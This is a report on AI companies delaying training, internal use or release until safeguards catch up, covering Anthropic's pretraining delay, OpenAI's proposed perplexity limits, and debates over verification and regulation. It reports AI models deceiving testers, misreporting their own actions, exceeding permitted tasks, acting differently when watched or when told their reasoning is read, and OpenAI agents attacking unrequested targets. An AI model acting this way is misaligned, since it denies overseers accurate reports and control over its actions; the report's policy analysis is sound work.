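| Stage | What automation can shorten | What still needs people or time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a change | Running standard tests on every new model, searching logs | Deciding whether an odd result matters |
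| Assessment | Scoring tests, looking for jailbreaks | Laboratory trials with novices, expert judgement |
| Funding decision | Estimating the staff and computing power a project needs | Executives' choices, and the time that reassigned staff take to learn new work |
| Building | Writing code, producing training examples for classifiers | Construction, hiring specialists, vetting customers |
| Outside check | Repeating tests, analysing data | Interviews, access agreements, repairs by other organisations |

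AI could also take over some of the judgement in the right-hand column. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice and asked its models what they would have done next. Another Claude model preferred the AI's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because the sample included only poor choices by researchers, this doesn't show that models have better judgement overall, but their judgement is improving.

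Letting models make the judgement would save time but make the assessment somewhat less independent, as with Claude's review of the August Risk Report. A company could have models sort the evidence and draft the findings, and have people check a random sample as well as the cases the models flag.

Developers can't make cells grow faster in laboratory trials, but they can start the trials sooner. A developer could keep a laboratory, an approved procedure and a pool of volunteers ready, and begin a trial as soon as it has a working version of a model. Each trial would need new volunteers, because people who had practised in an earlier one would no longer be novices.

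## Delaying development until safeguards are ready

A company that can't build its safeguards any faster can slow model development instead. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next frontier model in November 2026 but moved the start to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei announced the change on 30 November, the same day OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become before safeguards catch up.

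Amodei used to think that slowing down made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, so extra time would have helped little. He changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because of the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time to improve alignment.

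### Where each delay acts

Delaying a stage of development helps only with dangers that arise after that stage. If a company delays pretraining, it postpones every danger from the new model. If it delays using a finished model for research, it slows the automation of research, but someone could still steal the weights. If it delays only the release, customers can't misuse the model, but staff can still use it.

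| Measure | What it holds back | Status in early December 2026 | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining of its next frontier model | In force until at least January | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model to make future models more capable | Adopted as an experiment | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's release pause | General release of new frontier models | In force | Anthropic |
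| OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra | Release of that model | Shelved in September | OpenAI |
| Amodei's legal wait of 60 to 90 days | The same research use, at every frontier developer | Proposed | Congress sets the period, and an agency could extend it |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Development beyond an agreed level | Proposed, with no figure | Not settled |

Anthropic's 14-day wait begins when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. Mathur reports that staff can still use the model for security, alignment and safety work once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. Safety researchers therefore get it up to two weeks before capability researchers. Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

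The law Amodei wants would go further than a longer wait. It would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and it would let regulators block training, internal use or release if they found the risk unacceptable. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep the cycle of AI building better AI from running out of control.

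OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it over safety concerns. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking first (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI could hold the model back fairly easily. Customers already had GPT-6 Astra, and the company had added two more GPT-6 models the week before (Israel National News, *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

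### What a company can do in two or six weeks

A six-week delay is long enough to fix many ordinary faults. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though the total doesn't show how many an attacker could have used. Amodei said AI was uncovering flaws on this scale across the industry. Anthropic also moved staff to safety work and began replacing outside software with its own. Before using a major new algorithm in training, it now assesses whether the algorithm would make models less safe or harder to monitor. These assessments can continue after the delay ends.

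A six-week delay is most useful for finishing work that is nearly ready, because larger projects take much longer. The first phase of Anthropic's extreme-security project took six months, and its ASL-3 safeguards took 20 months. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

In 14 days, a company can run its standard tests and several automated jailbreak searches, which take a day or two each. It can't complete a three-week exercise like those in which outside researchers attacked the monitoring systems at OpenAI and Anthropic. A 60-day wait would leave time for such an exercise and more than a month of repairs.

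Even a longer pause can end without establishing whether a model is safe. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks because of Astra's skill at hacking. Safety testers then found that the model detected it was being tested about half the time. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. The testers said they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The pause had given OpenAI time to tighten security, but nobody had a test that could determine whether Astra was aligned.

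### How research continues during a wait

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of Amodei's waiting period using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to each new frontier model. It is limited because researchers meanwhile keep working with the previous frontier model, which is only slightly worse.

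A delay of 126 days is well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a full year's delay would require waiting about 174 days after each new AI system. The true figure would probably be higher, because each day of waiting achieved less in the 60-day case than in the 14-day case. These results depend on the model's assumptions. If each new AI system were a much better researcher than the last, losing access to it for two months would slow a company more.

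While a company delays pretraining, its researchers can keep improving algorithms and its processors can run something else, as most of those freed from Astra did in August. A training run that starts in January can use any improvements made since November. Anthropic's next model may therefore arrive six weeks late but be somewhat better than the one it would have trained in the autumn, which would delay AI capabilities by less than six weeks. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points.

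### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's proposal would hold development at a certain level of capability until safeguards were ready, however long that took. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggest that society should limit how much smarter than people AI may become, because people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. They also suggest that developers should have to show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of thresholds. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they think perplexity, used alongside other tests, is the most promising basis for those thresholds.

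To work out a model's perplexity, developers test how well it predicts a passage it hasn't seen before. At each point, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(average of log p)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score zero. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing important mathematical results about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the third model.

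Pachocki, whose proposal OpenAI published, wants developers to promise not to pass an agreed limit until they reach a specific safety milestone. For example, they might agree to stop at a score of 0.70 until somebody invents a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. The score has tracked progress since GPT-3.5, while most benchmarks stopped being useful within a few years. It also reflects gains from better algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz thought it "directionally much better than just compute" for that reason, though he was unsure it was the right measure for pacing.

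Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued against relying on this kind of limit alone. His main objection was that pretraining loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, such as those between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. A limit of 0.89 would have allowed OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, although o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's version of the capability index, according to IT之家. The same limit would have blocked GPT-4.5, which was less capable than o3.

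Kaplan also thinks companies could game the measure. A developer under a limit would want its model to look worse at prediction than it was. OpenAI reports its scores on its own internal code, so a rival facing the same test might leave most code out of pretraining and teach it to the model later. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. If the rewards are badly designed, a model can learn to chase scores or pursue unintended aims.

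Pachocki had already acknowledged some of these problems, including the effect of training after pretraining. He also pointed out that nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, smaller improvements will bring larger gains in ability, so evenly spaced limits would allow increasingly large jumps. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Microsoft's AI chief that different companies' scores aren't directly comparable.

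The best estimate of how much such a limit would slow progress comes from open-weight models. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that reasoning models built on equally good pretraining still improved 52% as fast as the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A limit on perplexity could therefore at most halve the speed of progress. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, models would still gain about 7 points a year. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' private models, particularly if a limit led them to put all their effort into post-training.

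Kaplan would combine benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and figures on how much AI is speeding up research. He would add outside evaluators and a waiting period before a new model helps to build its successor. This combination would be harder to game than a single score, but also harder for rival companies to agree on, because they would have to set a threshold for each measure and choose who decides what happens when the measures conflict.

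### Why companies don't want to stop alone

While one company waits, its rivals can release better models and attract its customers, investors and researchers. Amodei described six weeks as "substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. OpenAI said its pause in training and evaluation in September came at a "real competitive cost", and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes the company's argument that progress needs shared standards so that more cautious developers aren't at a disadvantage.

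Anthropic made a similar argument in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what others did. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic still promised to match its competitors' safeguards, and to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

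The promise to delay rarely applies for long if the leading companies are only a few months apart. Anthropic did give up some of its lead earlier in the year by holding Mythos back from February to June. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei later estimated this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a real loss, but it chose to do so case by case.

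The argument for dropping the commitment also assumes that a company that stopped would not persuade others to stop. Yet Amodei believes that good practices spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in adopting those practices. He called this a "race to the top" and thinks it works best when Anthropic is ahead. Both views could be right, because rivals give up far less by publishing a risk report than by stopping a training run, so they are more likely to copy the report.

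Critics object most strongly to how the commitment ended. Mowshowitz wrote that many people had relied on the commitment when making important decisions. He also argued that if Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry describe what AI safety requires, its smaller plans for itself are presumably not enough. He cited Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic doesn't follow those recommendations even while it is ahead, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

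Anthropic had revised an important promise before. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4, the level of safeguards above ASL-3, by the time its models needed ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, its policy no longer contained the detailed warning signs it had promised for ASL-4. Anthropic replied that it had changed the system openly in October 2024.

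Such changes have a reasonable defence. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) compared companies' early commitments to the first version of a product, which they release and then improve as they learn. Waiting for mature rules could take decades. This defence works well for test methods and lists of safeguards, which should change with the evidence, but less well for a promise to stop, because people value that promise mainly for the occasions when keeping it becomes difficult.

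The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement on 18 November that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organizers cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed it within a week. Nathan Calvin, another critic, included the same decision in a list of complaints about the company. Amodei replied with a list of Anthropic's costly choices, including the Mythos delay, unusually strict biological filters and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) accepts that these choices came at a substantial cost, but they don't address the complaint that Anthropic no longer has to stop.

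### Whether outsiders can check a delay

Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date for pretraining. Tech Trenches argues that outsiders therefore can't confirm the delay, and they won't see the day training begins either. The one piece of independent support is Anthropic's share-offering document, filed publicly on 26 October, which disclosed that the company had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. A false statement there could have brought legal trouble, so Anthropic probably did move the date. The filing also shows that Anthropic decided on the delay before it announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research.

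The 14-day wait is harder to check. Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and which would improve future models, and many projects do both. Amodei suggested that an evaluator could judge the difference, but Tech Trenches found nothing in his essay about who would check the 14 days or publish a record of which jobs used the new model.

METR's staff inside Anthropic could do much of the work of verifying a delay if they had access to the right logs. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. They could compare a training run's planned and actual start dates, and look for research jobs that used a new model too soon. They would find it harder to tell why a date had moved, because runs also start late when chips or data aren't ready. A condition would be easier to check than a date. For example, Anthropic could list the security tests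 it must pass before pretraining begins, and evaluators could confirm that it had passed them.

Verification becomes more important when several companies or countries slow down together. Anthropic earlier proposed a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, and said that all the leading developers would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed. Scientific American noted that the proposal lacked specifics, and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that it was a genuine call to slow down.

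### Whether rivals gain

According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, and the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. These releases show how quickly a rival could take advantage of a delay longer than Anthropic's. They don't show that Google gained from Anthropic's delay, because it must have developed the models earlier.

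Anthropic and OpenAI also kept releasing products after their leaders called for a slower pace. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 in November. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day the training delay was announced, which suggests investors didn't expect the delay to do much harm. However, some funds had to buy the shares that day because a major stock index was adding the company.

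A legally required wait would stop American companies from skipping it to get ahead of one another, but it wouldn't bind Chinese companies. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. If the 60-day wait delayed development by 126 days in total, as Gould and Bostock estimate, it could use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead. Amodei would protect the lead with export controls while seeking cooperation with China. He rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

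Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project draws the opposite conclusion from the short lead. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the United States could manage alone. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race. Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs, which neither can reliably measure.

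### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape regulation to serve themselves. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argued that established companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut newcomers out. Tech Trenches argues that the cost of compliance would also favor established companies. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its share offering and can easily pay for government tests and an embedded evaluator, while a smaller company trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs.

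The charge is stronger against the testing rules than against the waiting period. Amodei's waiting period applies to new frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would mostly slow the leading companies. A company catching up with existing models might never have to wait. Amodei also argues that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since one careless developer could endanger the public even if all the others were careful.

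Le Pogam also worries about the regulator, because Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but nothing about controlling officials who could shut it down. Political pressure could also make those officials too lenient. Critics of the NRC's recent inspection cuts fear this has happened with nuclear plants.

The details of a law would show more clearly whom it served. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. It would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state rules, though an Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would revise that part. Amodei's November plan is considerably stricter. It would let states go further than federal law and let regulators block a model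 because its safeguards had fallen behind its capabilities. But he hasn't published a bill to give regulators that power, so Congress would still have to decide which models to cover and what evidence would justify blocking one.
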